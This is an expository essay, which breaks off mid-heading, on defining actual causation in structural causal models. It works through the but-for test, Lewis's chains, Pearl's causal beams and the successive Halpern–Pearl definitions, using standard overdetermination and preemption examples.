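# Actual causation in structural causal models: simpler definitions and the explanation of failures

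## Structural causal models and the but-for test

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and the particular events that brought it about, such as the fire that burned down one forest last August and the match that somebody dropped there. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to define it. Most recent attempts use structural causal models, a formalism developed largely by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which equations describe how each thing in a situation depends on the others. Pearl developed a first definition between 1998 and 2000. He and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, replaced it in 2001 and again in 2005. Halpern simplified the result in 2015, and several others have proposed rival definitions.

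Many things happen before a house burns down, or before an AI system deletes the wrong files while its monitor stays silent, but only some of them cause the damage. Anyone investigating the failure needs a way to tell which ones. A definition of actual causation, applied to a description of the case, gives a list of causes. Two definitions can give different lists for the same description, so an investigator who has all the facts right could still name the wrong cause. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the definitions agree on most simple cases.

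Claims about actual causation concern particular events, unlike general causal claims. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. The general claim can be true even if the claim about David is false, for example because asbestos caused his cancer. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that claims about particular cases depend on how events actually played out, and that people mostly make them afterwards. It may be hard to predict whether Suzy will hit a window with a stone, but easy to say after the window breaks that her throw broke it.

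### Building a model

In Halpern's first example, an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down.

A structural causal model of this story has two sorts of variable. The outside variables (the literature says "exogenous") take their values from factors that the model leaves out. Here there is one, U, which is a pair of numbers (i, j): i is 1 if circumstances lead the arsonist to drop the match, and j is 1 if they produce lightning. The inside, or "endogenous", variables each have an equation. There are three of them: MD (match dropped), L (lightning) and FF (forest fire), each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose first that the forest is damp enough that neither the match nor the lightning could burn it down alone. Writing ∧ for "and", the equations are:

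- MD = i
- L = j
- FF = L ∧ MD

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in a structural equation to an assignment statement in a programming language. Unlike in algebra, the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and not the reverse. They also treat each equation as a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others.

The models in this literature are nearly always acyclic, meaning that the inside variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only outside variables and earlier inside variables. There is therefore no feedback. Halpern and Pearl point out that giving events time stamps can usually remove apparent feedback. In an acyclic model, the values of the outside variables determine all the others. A choice of values for the outside variables is called a context, written u. In the context (1, 1), solving the equations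 in order gives MD = 1, L = 1 and FF = 1 ∧ 1 = 1. In the context (1, 0), there is a match but no lightning, so FF = 0.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the context and all other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the lightning, we replace L = j with L = 0 and solve again in the same context (1, 1). MD is still 1 but L is 0, so FF = 0. We write (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ to mean that in model M and context u, φ would be true if X were set to x. Here, (M, (1, 1)) ⊨ [L ← 0](FF = 0). Without an intervention, (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is actually true in that model and context.

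An intervention affects only the variables downstream of it. Setting FF to 0 leaves L = 1 and MD = 1, so the forest fails to burn in spite of the match and the lightning. A test for causes has to exclude the backward reasoning people sometimes use ("if there had been no fire, there can't have been any lightning"), or effects would count as causes of their causes. *Causation* (Lewis 1973) gives the example of a barometer. If the reading had been higher, the sensible conclusion is that the barometer would have been wrong, not that the air pressure would have been higher.

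Halpern and Pearl aren't trying to reduce causation to something else, which is their reply to the objection that a definition built on causal equations is circular. The equations hold general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to decide a particular case, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. The equations and the context together determine what happened and what would have happened under any intervention. But as Hitchcock stresses, they don't directly show which events were actual causes, so a definition is still needed.

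### The but-for test

The simplest definition says that a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if:

1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, so that both the cause and the outcome actually occurred; and
2. for some other value x′ of X, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where ¬ means "not".

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The test works well in the damp forest, where setting either L or MD to 0 prevents the fire, so both the lightning and the match are causes.

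It's not a defect that two events pass the test. Newspapers and courts often single out "the" cause, but Lewis treated that selection as a separate matter, and most later definitions follow him in specifying only when an event is one of the causes. It is also fairly safe to call an event a cause if it passes the test. Halpern proved that a but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, so they can disagree only about events that fail the but-for test.

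Unfortunately, some events fail it that plainly shouldn't. Dry out the forest, so that the match or the lightning would be enough alone. One equation changes, with ∨ for "or":

- FF = L ∨ MD

In the context (1, 1) there is still a match, a lightning strike and a fire. Set L to 0 and FF = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. Set MD to 0 and FF = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. The forest burns either way, so neither event is a but-for cause, and the test finds no cause at all for a fire that had, if anything, one too many. This is overdetermination: two or more events occur, each enough for the outcome without the other. According to Hitchcock most people judge that both events are causes in such a case, though he allows that they might instead be parts of one joint cause. (Setting both variables to 0 does prevent the fire, so a but-for test on sets of events would pick out the pair.)

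### Suzy and Billy

The second failure is preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome and preempts a backup that would otherwise have done so. Hitchcock traces the objection to at least 1925. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.

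Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't. But a model with only three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (bottle shatters), and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT, can't separate them. It is the dry forest with the names changed, and any definition that calls Suzy's throw a cause in that model must say the same of Billy's. Halpern and Pearl therefore add the fact that people cite when asked why it was Suzy, namely whose rock hit. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The context makes ST = 1 and BT = 1, and the other equations are:

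- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The ¬SH in the second line represents Suzy's rock arriving first. Solving the equations in order gives SH = 1, BH = 1 ∧ 0 = 0 and BS = 1. The first row of the table shows these actual values, and each of the other rows shows the result of an intervention.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
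| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SH ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BH ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 and BT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test correctly rules out Billy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it. But the test also wrongly rules out Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if she hadn't thrown. No single change to any of the four earlier variables prevents the shattering, so the test identifies no cause for it.

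Overdetermination and preemption are still the standard hard cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which presents a method for computing causal explanations in probabilistic models, uses them as the two patterns in its synthetic evaluation because changing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged.

Whether it matters that the but-for test misses Suzy depends on the purpose of the explanation. People explain failures to repair what broke, to prevent the next failure, or to decide who is to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, hold that prediction and rational deliberation don't require the concept of actual causation. The bottle example seems to support them on prevention, because anyone who wants the next bottle to survive has to stop both children, and the last row of the table shows this without a definition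 of "cause". Blame is different, as in the legal example Halpern and Pearl cite of two fires advancing on a house, where fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. Many juries would call A the actual cause, yet a but-for test would clear whoever lit it. I suspect repair falls in between for most investigators, who need to find the part that actually failed but would also want to know about the second fault that was about to do the same damage.

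The but-for test counts Suzy's throw as a cause if the outcome is described more finely. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so its shattering at that exact time depends on the throw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why Lewis did not accept describing outcomes this finely as a general policy. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the exact time and manner of his death, so the test would count the dinner as a cause of his death.

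### Lewis's chains

Lewis's own repair was to let causes act through intermediate events. On his 1973 definition, restated for structural models, X = x causes Z = z if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain is a but-for cause of the next, even if X = x is not itself a but-for cause of Z = z.

This does handle some cases of preemption. Suppose Billy politely lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she doesn't. Let SF be 1 if Suzy's rock is flying towards the bottle:

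- ST = 1
- BT = ¬ST
- SF = ST
- BS = SF ∨ BT

Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause of the shattering, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But the rock's flight depends on her throw, and the shattering depends on the flight. We can check the second step by setting SF, the variable for the flight, to 0, as if the rock vanished in mid-air. The intervention doesn't change anything upstream, so Suzy has still thrown and Billy still hasn't, and BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. This chain of dependence makes Suzy's throw a cause. Hitchcock notes that the result depends on including SF in the model, since without it no chain of dependence links the throw to the shattering.

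Chains don't help in the original story, where both children throw, because the last step of any chain must be a but-for cause of the shattering, and the table shows that there isn't one. Adding variables for the flight of Suzy's rock doesn't help either, because if her rock disappeared at any point along the way, Billy's would still shatter the bottle. Philosophers call this case late preemption, because only the bottle's breaking stops Billy, and they call the case with the polite Billy early preemption, because he drops out before the bottle breaks.

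Chains of dependence fail in the dry forest for the same reason. If the lightning ignites a tree, which then ignites the forest, the match would still burn the forest down without the burning tree. Lewis set symmetrical cases of overdetermination aside in a footnote "because I lack firm naive opinions about them". That may be reasonable for a philosopher choosing test cases, but an investigator who finds two faults, each enough to bring the system down, cannot set the case aside.

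Chains also produce causes where there are none. Hitchcock's example has Suzy throwing at a window while Billy, who wants the window intact, leaps up and blocks her rock. With BB for "Billy blocks" and WB for "window breaks":

- ST = 1
- BB = ST
- WB = ST ∧ ¬BB

The actual values are ST = 1, BB = 1 and WB = 0. Billy's block depends on Suzy's throw, since he does not block if ST = 0. The window's remaining intact depends on the block, since WB = 1 if Suzy throws and BB = 0. These dependences form a chain, so by Lewis's definition Suzy's throw caused the window to remain intact. The plain but-for test correctly gives the opposite result, because the window would also be intact if ST = 0.

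Lewis stood by the verdict in cases of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that people who resist it confuse what events of that type generally do (rocks break windows) with what this one did, which was to provoke the block that saved the glass. The reply is consistent, but its consequences are hard to accept. An engineer who followed it would have to count an attack on a server as a cause of the server's staying up if the attack triggered the defence that stopped it. The main reason to accept such verdicts was that causal chains seemed necessary for handling preemption, but chains solve only part of that problem. Pearl and Halpern instead keep the but-for test and apply it with some of the other variables set to chosen values.

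## Pearl's causal beams and the first two Halpern–Pearl definitions

A but-for test with some other variables set by hand finds more causes than the plain test, and it can easily find too many. In the example of two fires advancing on a house, the burning of the house depends on fire A if we suppose that nobody lit fire B, which correctly makes fire A a cause. But it also depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody lit fire A, even though fire B arrived too late to burn anything. Halpern and Pearl therefore restrict the contingencies, or settings of other variables, under which we can apply the test. A contingency must not disturb the process that actually produced the outcome, but this condition is hard to state in terms of equations.

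### Sustenance and causal beams

Pearl's own definition appeared in a technical report in 1998 and, in a revised form, in chapter 10 of his book *Causality* in 2000. Pearl (2013), in *The Actual Cause*, the online edition of that chapter, builds the account on an idea called sustenance, which combines aspects of necessity and sufficiency. Let W be a set of other inside variables. In a given context, X = x sustains Y = y relative to W if:

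1. X = x and Y = y both actually hold;
2. with X set to x, Y = y under every setting of W; and
3. for some other value x′ and at least one setting w′ of W, setting X to x′ and W to w′ gives a different value of Y.

In the dry forest, where FF = L ∨ MD, the match sustains the fire relative to the lightning. With MD = 1 the forest burns whether L is 0 or 1, and with L = 0 it burns only if MD = 1. In the damp forest, where FF = L ∧ MD, the match does not sustain the fire relative to the lightning, because without lightning there is no fire even if the arsonist drops the match. The match does sustain the fire relative to an empty W, because sustaining is then the same as the but-for test, which the match passes.

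A lot therefore depends on what goes into W, and sustenance alone can't tell Suzy from Billy. Suppose W contains only Suzy's throw. If Billy throws, the bottle shatters whether or not she does, and if neither of them throws it survives. So Billy's throw sustains the shattering relative to Suzy's, just as hers does relative to his. Pearl's response was that the process linking cause and effect has to enter the definition. He described the process by applying the idea of sustenance to one equation at a time, which gives a simplified model called a causal beam. Call the variables on the right-hand side of a variable's equation its parents. To build a beam in a given context:

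1. For each inside variable, find a minimal set of parents whose actual values are enough to produce the variable's actual value, whatever values the other parents take. These are its sustaining parents.
2. Fix the variable's other parents, at their actual values if possible. The variable must still respond to its sustaining parents, so that some change in them would change it. If it doesn't respond, fix one or more of the other parents at a value where it does. The values chosen for different equations must not contradict each other.
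3. Put the fixed values into the equations and run the ordinary but-for test on what remains.

Pearl's best-known example, the desert traveller, comes from a legal puzzle that Crocker (2016) traces to a three-line footnote by J. A. McLaughlin in the *Harvard Law Review*. One wrongdoer puts salt in a hiker's water keg, another steals the keg, and the hiker dies of thirst. McLaughlin asked who killed the hiker but gave no answer. Crocker, who writes on criminal law, had published an answer in 1994 and returned to the puzzle because he thought that answer was wrong.

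In Pearl's version, one enemy puts cyanide in the traveller's canteen and another, who doesn't know about the poison, shoots a hole in it. The water runs out before the traveller drinks any, and he dies of thirst. Let P be 1 if the first enemy poisons the water, X if the second shoots the canteen, C if the traveller swallows cyanide, D if he dehydrates and Y if he dies. The context makes P = 1 and X = 1, and the other equations are:

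- C = P ∧ ¬X
- D = X
- Y = C ∨ D

The actual values are C = 0, D = 1 and Y = 1. Neither enemy's act is a but-for cause of the death, since without the shot he would have drunk the poison, and without the poison he would still have had no water. The beam looks like this:

| Variable | Actual value | Sustaining parent | Parent we fix | Equation in the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | X | P = 1 | C = ¬X |
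| D | 1 | X | none | D = X |
| Y | 1 | D | C = 0 | Y = D |

The first row holds because an empty canteen (X = 1) is enough to keep the traveller from swallowing cyanide, whether or not the water was poisoned. The last row holds because dehydration is enough to kill him, whether or not he swallowed cyanide. Together, the equations give Y = D = X, so setting X to 0 in the beam gives Y = 0, and the shot is a cause of the death. Changing P has no effect on Y in the beam, so the poisoning is not a cause. The beam isolates the route by which the traveller actually died. It does not predict what would have happened without the shot, since he would then have died of cyanide.

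This story has the same structure as the bottle story. The shot corresponds to Suzy's throw and the poison to Billy's. Swallowing the cyanide corresponds to Billy's rock hitting the bottle, and neither happens. In the bottle story, a beam gives BS = SH = ST, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

Which enemy caused the traveller's death depends on when he got thirsty. Suppose he drank before the bullet struck, and the poison killed him before thirst could. Then C = P, and D = X ∧ ¬P because he can't die of thirst if cyanide has killed him. This gives C = 1 and D = 0. The sustaining parent of Y is C, and the beam gives Y = C = P, so the poisoner killed him. An investigator who doesn't know the order of events can assign a probability to each order, which is also the probability that the corresponding enemy's act was the cause. Pearl intended the account for this kind of calculation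 as well as for explaining cases where the facts are known.

In both versions we could fix the other parents at their actual values. Pearl calls such a beam natural, and an event that passes the but-for test in a natural beam is an actual cause. In the dry forest, the match doesn't pass in any natural beam. MD = 1 is enough for FF = 1, but if we fix the lightning at its actual value, L = 1, then FF = 1 ∨ MD, which is always 1. We have to set L to 0 to get FF = MD. If an event passes only in a beam that isn't natural, Pearl calls it a contributory cause, so the match and the lightning are both contributory causes of the fire. The label fits the mixed opinions people have about overdetermination, but a court deciding whether the arsonist is liable would still need to know whether contributing is enough.

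Causal beams give the wrong answer when an intermediate variable carries more information than the outcome needs. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass. In a model with only the two votes, V₁ and V₂, and the result, each vote is a contributory cause, as in the dry forest. This changes when we add a machine that counts the votes, so that M = V₁ + V₂ and the measure passes if M is at least 1. The actual count is 2, and neither vote alone is enough to make it 2, so both are sustaining parents of M and there is nothing to fix. Changing V₁ to 0 in the beam gives M = 1, and the measure still passes. Neither vote is now a cause of any kind, but adding a machine that counts correctly shouldn't affect whether the votes are causes. Halpern and Pearl also claim that the result has no cause at all in the beam, though the count seems to be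 one, since the measure fails if we set M to 0.

Halpern and Pearl objected that the choice of which variables a beam fixes depends only on each variable and its parents, not on the cause and effect in question. They kept Pearl's idea of testing under contingencies but dropped the requirement to build a new model first. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticizes Pearl's approach more broadly. It argues that Pearl starts from the simple intuition that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, then leaves it for "complicated technical notions" and never returns to it. Definitions that do return to it now compete with Halpern and Pearl's.

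### The original definition

Halpern and Pearl (2001) choose a contingency for one particular cause and effect. To test whether X = x caused an outcome φ, divide the inside variables into two groups. The group Z contains X and stands for the process leading from the cause to the outcome. The group W contains everything off to the side. X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) under the original definition if three conditions hold:

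- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ.
- **AC2.** There is some division into Z and W, some value x′ of X and some setting w′ of W such that:
  - **(a)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ; and
  - **(b)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

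AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency, which Halpern and Pearl describe as a breakdown of some mechanisms while the context remains the same. If W is empty, AC2(a) is the plain but-for test, so every but-for cause passes it.

AC2(b) restricts which contingencies are allowed. The outcome must still happen when the cause is back at its actual value and the contingency is still in place. It must also still happen if we then return any of the variables in the process to their actual values. If it doesn't, the contingency itself has affected the outcome, and the change in AC2(a) was not due to the cause alone. Hitchcock points out that AC2(b) is satisfied automatically if w′ consists of the actual values of W, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

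AC3 is needed because the candidate X can be a set of variables. If dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would pass AC1 and AC2 as a pair, since we can change the match and leave the sneeze alone. AC3 removes the sneeze by requiring X to be minimal. The minimal cause was a single event in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples, and Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz and, independently, Mark Hopkins proved that it always is under the original definition.

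The original definition handles overdetermination easily. To test whether the match is a cause in the dry forest, we put the lightning in W and set it to 0. Without the match, FF = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so AC2(a) holds. With the match, FF = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so setting the lightning to 0 doesn't prevent the fire by itself, and AC2(b) holds. The match is therefore a cause, and by the same steps so is the lightning. The definition has no separate category of contributory causes.

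It also handles the counting machine. The test for V₁ sets V₂ to 0. The measure then fails if V₁ = 0, because the count is 0, and passes if V₁ = 1, because the count is 1. The measure still passes if M is returned to its actual value of 2. Setting V₂ to 0 changes the count from 2 to 1, so this contingency would fail if AC2(b) required every variable in the process to keep its actual value. Halpern and Pearl use this example to explain why AC2(b) requires this only of the outcome.

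We can first test Suzy's throw in the rock-throwing story, where the equations were SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. We put BT in W and set it to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. If she does, her rock hits and the bottle shatters. Returning SH to 1 or BH to 0 then makes no difference, because they already have those values. Suzy's throw therefore passes both halves of AC2. Hitchcock gets the same result by putting BH in W instead and holding it at its actual value of 0, so the second half of AC2 holds by the shortcut. We then only have to suppose that Billy's rock didn't hit, not that he didn't throw it.

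The mirror-image contingency for Billy sets ST to 0. If Billy doesn't throw either, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. If he throws, then SH = 0, BH = 1 and the bottle shatters. But AC2(b) also requires that the bottle shatter when we return BH to its actual value, 0. Then BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the bottle survives even though Billy has thrown, and the contingency is not allowed.

No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. The bottle survives without his throw only if Suzy's rock doesn't hit it, so the contingency has to make SH = 0, either directly or by stopping her from throwing. Once SH = 0, the bottle can shatter only if BH = 1. If BH is in Z, we can reset it to its actual value, 0. If BH is in W, the contingency must already have set it to 0, or the bottle would have shattered even without Billy's throw. Either way, the bottle is intact after Billy throws, so AC2(b) fails.

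BH is held at 0 because that is its actual value, although it may seem odd to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws with perfect aim, and his rock still doesn't hit. If Billy's throw had shattered the bottle, it would have done so through events that actually occurred, and the one event it needed, his rock hitting an intact bottle, did not occur.

### A gun that nobody fired

The guard has a gap, which Hopkins and Pearl exposed in 2003. A prisoner will die if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. Let A be 1 if the first man loads the gun, B if the second man fires it, and C if the third man shoots. Then:

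- D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In fact the first man loads the gun, the second man doesn't fire, and the third man shoots the prisoner dead. So A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

The plain but-for test gives the right answer here. Without the third man's shot, D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0, so the shot is a cause. D is still 1 without the loading, so the loading is not a cause. The case involves no overdetermination, since only one of the two ways of killing the prisoner was complete.

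The original definition nevertheless counts the loading as a cause of death. W can contain B and C, with B set to 1 and C to 0, so that the second man fires and the third man does not. If the gun isn't loaded, D = (0 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 0, so AC2(a) holds. If it is loaded, D = (1 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 1. Z contains only A and D, and returning them to their actual values leaves the prisoner dead, so AC2(b) holds. The loading counts as a cause because the contingency replaces the shot that killed the prisoner with one that was never fired, and that second shot depends on the loading.

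Halpern and Pearl changed one clause in response. Halpern, in survey slides on the subject, labels the 2005 version "improved (i.e., corrected)". In the updated definition, AC2(b) becomes:

- **(b)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome now has to survive the whole contingency and also every part of it. Any variable in W that we leave out of W′ goes back to following its own equation. For the loaded gun, with A = 1 throughout, there are four parts to check:

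| Part of the contingency we apply | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B ← 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C ← 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ← 1 and C ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row fails because if we stop the third man and leave the second man as he was, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded. No other contingency works either. For D to be 0 when the gun isn't loaded, the contingency must set C to 0, and for D to be 1 when it is loaded, the contingency must also set B to 1. So under the updated definition, loading the gun was not a cause of the prisoner's death.

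The verdicts on the other cases stay the same. The match still qualifies as a cause because its contingency sets only one variable, L, and the fire burns whether or not we apply that setting. Suzy's throw qualifies for the same reason. Billy's throw still fails, because the new clause only adds checks to the old one.

The updated clause is still weaker than sustenance, which requires the outcome to hold under every setting of W, not only the chosen setting and its parts. Halpern and Pearl call an event a strong cause if it satisfies their definition and also sustains the outcome. In many of their examples, the causes are also strong causes. Where the two notions differ, they think the stronger one is too demanding.

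Hitchcock does not think the original definition needed correcting. The case of the loaded gun, he argues, is another instance of preemption, and a model with only A, B, C and D leaves out part of its structure, much as a model with only two throws and a shattering leaves out whose rock hit. He says that one more variable would put this right. A natural choice is F, equal to 1 if a bullet leaves the second man's gun:

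- F = A ∧ B
- D = F ∨ C

We can apply the original definition again with B set to 1 and C set to 0. If the first man doesn't load the gun, then F = 0 and the prisoner lives. If he does, F = 1 and the prisoner dies. But F is now part of the process, and the original definition's guard lets us return it to its actual value, which is 0 because no bullet left that gun. Then D = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, and the contingency fails. Putting F in W doesn't help, because we would have to set it to 0 to get the prisoner to survive without the loading, and he would then survive with it too. Adding F therefore keeps the loading from counting as a cause, just as adding BH did for Billy's throw.

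This reply works, and F is a natural variable to include, since any inquest would establish which guns had fired. I would still not rely on this reply as a general defence. The four-variable model describes every fact in the story correctly, and nothing in it shows that a variable is missing. In a small story, the builder can tell that something is missing because the verdict is clearly wrong. An investigator who needs the definition to supply the verdict for a model of forty components may not notice the error.

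In 2005 Halpern and Pearl repeated the claim that minimal causes are always single events, but Hitchcock notes that this holds only for their original definition. Under the updated definition, a set of events can be a cause even though no single event in it is, so testing events one at a time no longer guarantees a complete list of causes.

Some of the remaining counterexamples would survive any change to the guard. Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, describe two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. A bystander could have thrown himself in front of the first bullet but didn't. Let A stand for the first assassin's shot, B for the bystander's staying out of the way and C for the second assassin's shot. The equation for the man's death is again D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, this time with every variable equal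 to 1. If we set C to 0, the death depends on both A and B. The original and updated definitions count the bystander's inaction as a cause, along with both shots. Hopkins and Pearl think most people would not call his inaction a cause, since the other bullet would have killed the man anyway. A and B are interchangeable in the equation, so a definition based only on the equations and the actual values must classify them the same way.

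Another of their pairs of stories has the same equations as the example of polite Billy, who throws only if Suzy doesn't. In the first story, a man blows out a candle that had five minutes of wax left. Intuitively, he didn't cause the room to be dark an hour later, because the candle would have burned out by then. In the second, a man sets an alarm clock, and his wife, who would otherwise have set it for the same time, finds it set and leaves it. Intuitively, he did cause the alarm to go off. The two stories have the same equations and the same values, so any definition that relies only on these gets one of the stories wrong. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both men's actions as causes. Hopkins and Pearl attributed the difference to the kind of effect, since darkness is a lasting condition and an alarm going off is an event, and they proposed a richer language to express it.

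### Choosing a contingency

These definitions are hard to apply to real cases mainly because AC2 requires only that some contingency exist. We can show that an event is a cause by finding one contingency that works, which anyone can check in a few lines, but to show that an event is not a cause we have to rule out every contingency. The argument about Billy was short because his model is small and its equations leave few contingencies worth considering.

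A brute-force check would have been longer. Besides Billy's throw and the shattering, the model has three inside variables, and each can go in Z, go in W with the value 0, or go in W with the value 1. That makes 27 possible contingencies. The original guard also requires trying every way of returning variables in Z to their actual values, which makes 4³ = 64 settings. The updated guard covers every part of the contingency as well, which makes 6³ = 216. With ten such variables, the figures are about a million and about 60 million. Halpern and Pearl reduce the work a little by proving that any variable that keeps its actual value when we change the cause and apply the contingency can move from Z to W, so Z need only contain variables that change. But a person still has to find the contingency without guidance from the definitions.

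The freedom to choose also lets in contingencies that nobody would think of. In the story where Billy leaps up and blocks Suzy's rock, the original definition correctly denies that her throw caused the window to remain intact. If she doesn't throw, the window can't break, whatever Billy does. But suppose we add the flight of her rock, as we did to help Lewis with the polite Billy:

- ST = 1
- SF = ST
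- BB = ST
- WB = SF ∧ ¬BB

If we hold SF at its actual value of 1 and set ST to 0, Billy doesn't block, because Suzy hasn't thrown, yet her rock is in the air and the window breaks. So whether the window stays intact depends on her throw under this contingency. Neither the guard nor the updated guard rules the contingency out, because SF has its actual value. Hitchcock calls the supposition psychologically unnatural, because Suzy has to lull Billy into complacency by not throwing, and then her rock has to appear in mid-air too late for him to block it. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl dealt with cases like this by letting the modeller declare some combinations of settings impermissible, such as ST = 0 together with SF = 1. This gives the right verdict, but the modeller now has to supply a list of forbidden settings along with the equations, and two modellers who agree on every equation could disagree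 about the list.

It would be simpler to allow only actual values in the contingency, a restriction Hitchcock had used in 2001. AC2(b) would then always hold and so be unnecessary, and in the loaded-gun case the contingency couldn't have the second man firing. Halpern and Pearl knew of this option and rejected it because of overdetermination. With the lightning held at L = 1, the dry forest burns with or without the match, so neither the match nor the lightning could be a cause by itself. They took this to show that some causes can be detected only by setting other variables to values they didn't have. Halpern changed his mind in 2015, and his modified definition holds other variables at their actual values.

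## The modified definition, which holds other variables at their actual values

When we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point to what actually happened. Halpern based the modified definition on this observation. Under this definition, when we change the candidate cause, we may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had.

AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and AC2 becomes a single clause:

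- **AC2(aᵐ).** There is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w\*, and some setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ.

If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The witness consists of the frozen variables, their values and the new value x′. For Suzy's throw, the witness is BH frozen at 0 and ST changed to 0.

The modified definition drops the guard clause, AC2(b), because the clause can no longer fail. If the contingency contains only actual values, both versions of the clause only set variables to values they already had. The actual values therefore still satisfy every equation, including the replaced ones. An acyclic model has only one solution, so the actual values are that solution, and by AC1 they include the outcome. The modified definition also does not require deciding which variables belong to the process and which do not.

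### Running the test

The definition works as a procedure:

1. Choose a candidate, either one event or a set of events, and check that it and the outcome both occurred.
2. Choose which other variables to freeze at their actual values, possibly none.
3. Change the candidate. If it is a set, change every member.
4. Recompute everything else. If the outcome disappears, the candidate passes. If not, try another choice in step 2 or 3.
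5. If the candidate is a set, check that no smaller part of it passes with any choice of frozen variables.

The table applies this to three earlier cases: the bottle (SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH), the prisoner (D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where only the third man shot) and the dry forest (FF = L ∨ MD).

| Candidate | Frozen | Change | Result | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | BH = 0 | ST ← 0 | SH = 0, BS = 0 | yes |
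| Billy's throw | any choice | BT ← 0 | SH = 1, BS = 1 | no |
| Third man's shot | nothing | C ← 0 | D = 0 | yes |
| Loading the second man's gun | any choice | A ← 0 | C = 1, D = 1 | no |
| Match | any choice | MD ← 0 | L = 1, FF = 1 | no |
| Lightning | any choice | L ← 0 | MD = 1, FF = 1 | no |
| Match and lightning | nothing | MD ← 0, L ← 0 | FF = 0 | yes |

Ruling out Billy's throw as a cause now takes one line. Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not Billy throws, and freezing SH can only hold it at its actual value, 1, so the bottle always shatters. A brute-force check is also short, because each of the other three variables is either frozen or not, which gives eight cases instead of the updated definition's 216. With ten such variables, there would be 1,024 cases instead of about 60 million.

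Billy's throw isn't part of any larger cause either. Any set of changes that saves the bottle must stop Suzy's rock from hitting it, so the set must include her throw or the hit itself. Changing either one alone is enough to save the bottle if we hold BH at its actual value of 0, so a set that also includes Billy's throw is not minimal.

The loaded gun example is just as easy to handle. The second man didn't fire, so we can only hold B at 0, and the four-variable model gives the right answer without the 2005 guard or an extra variable for the bullet.

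*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* adopts the modified definition, whereas earlier probabilistic extensions started from the original one. It explicitly specifies one set of candidate causes and another set of variables that can be held at their actual values.

### Parts of a cause

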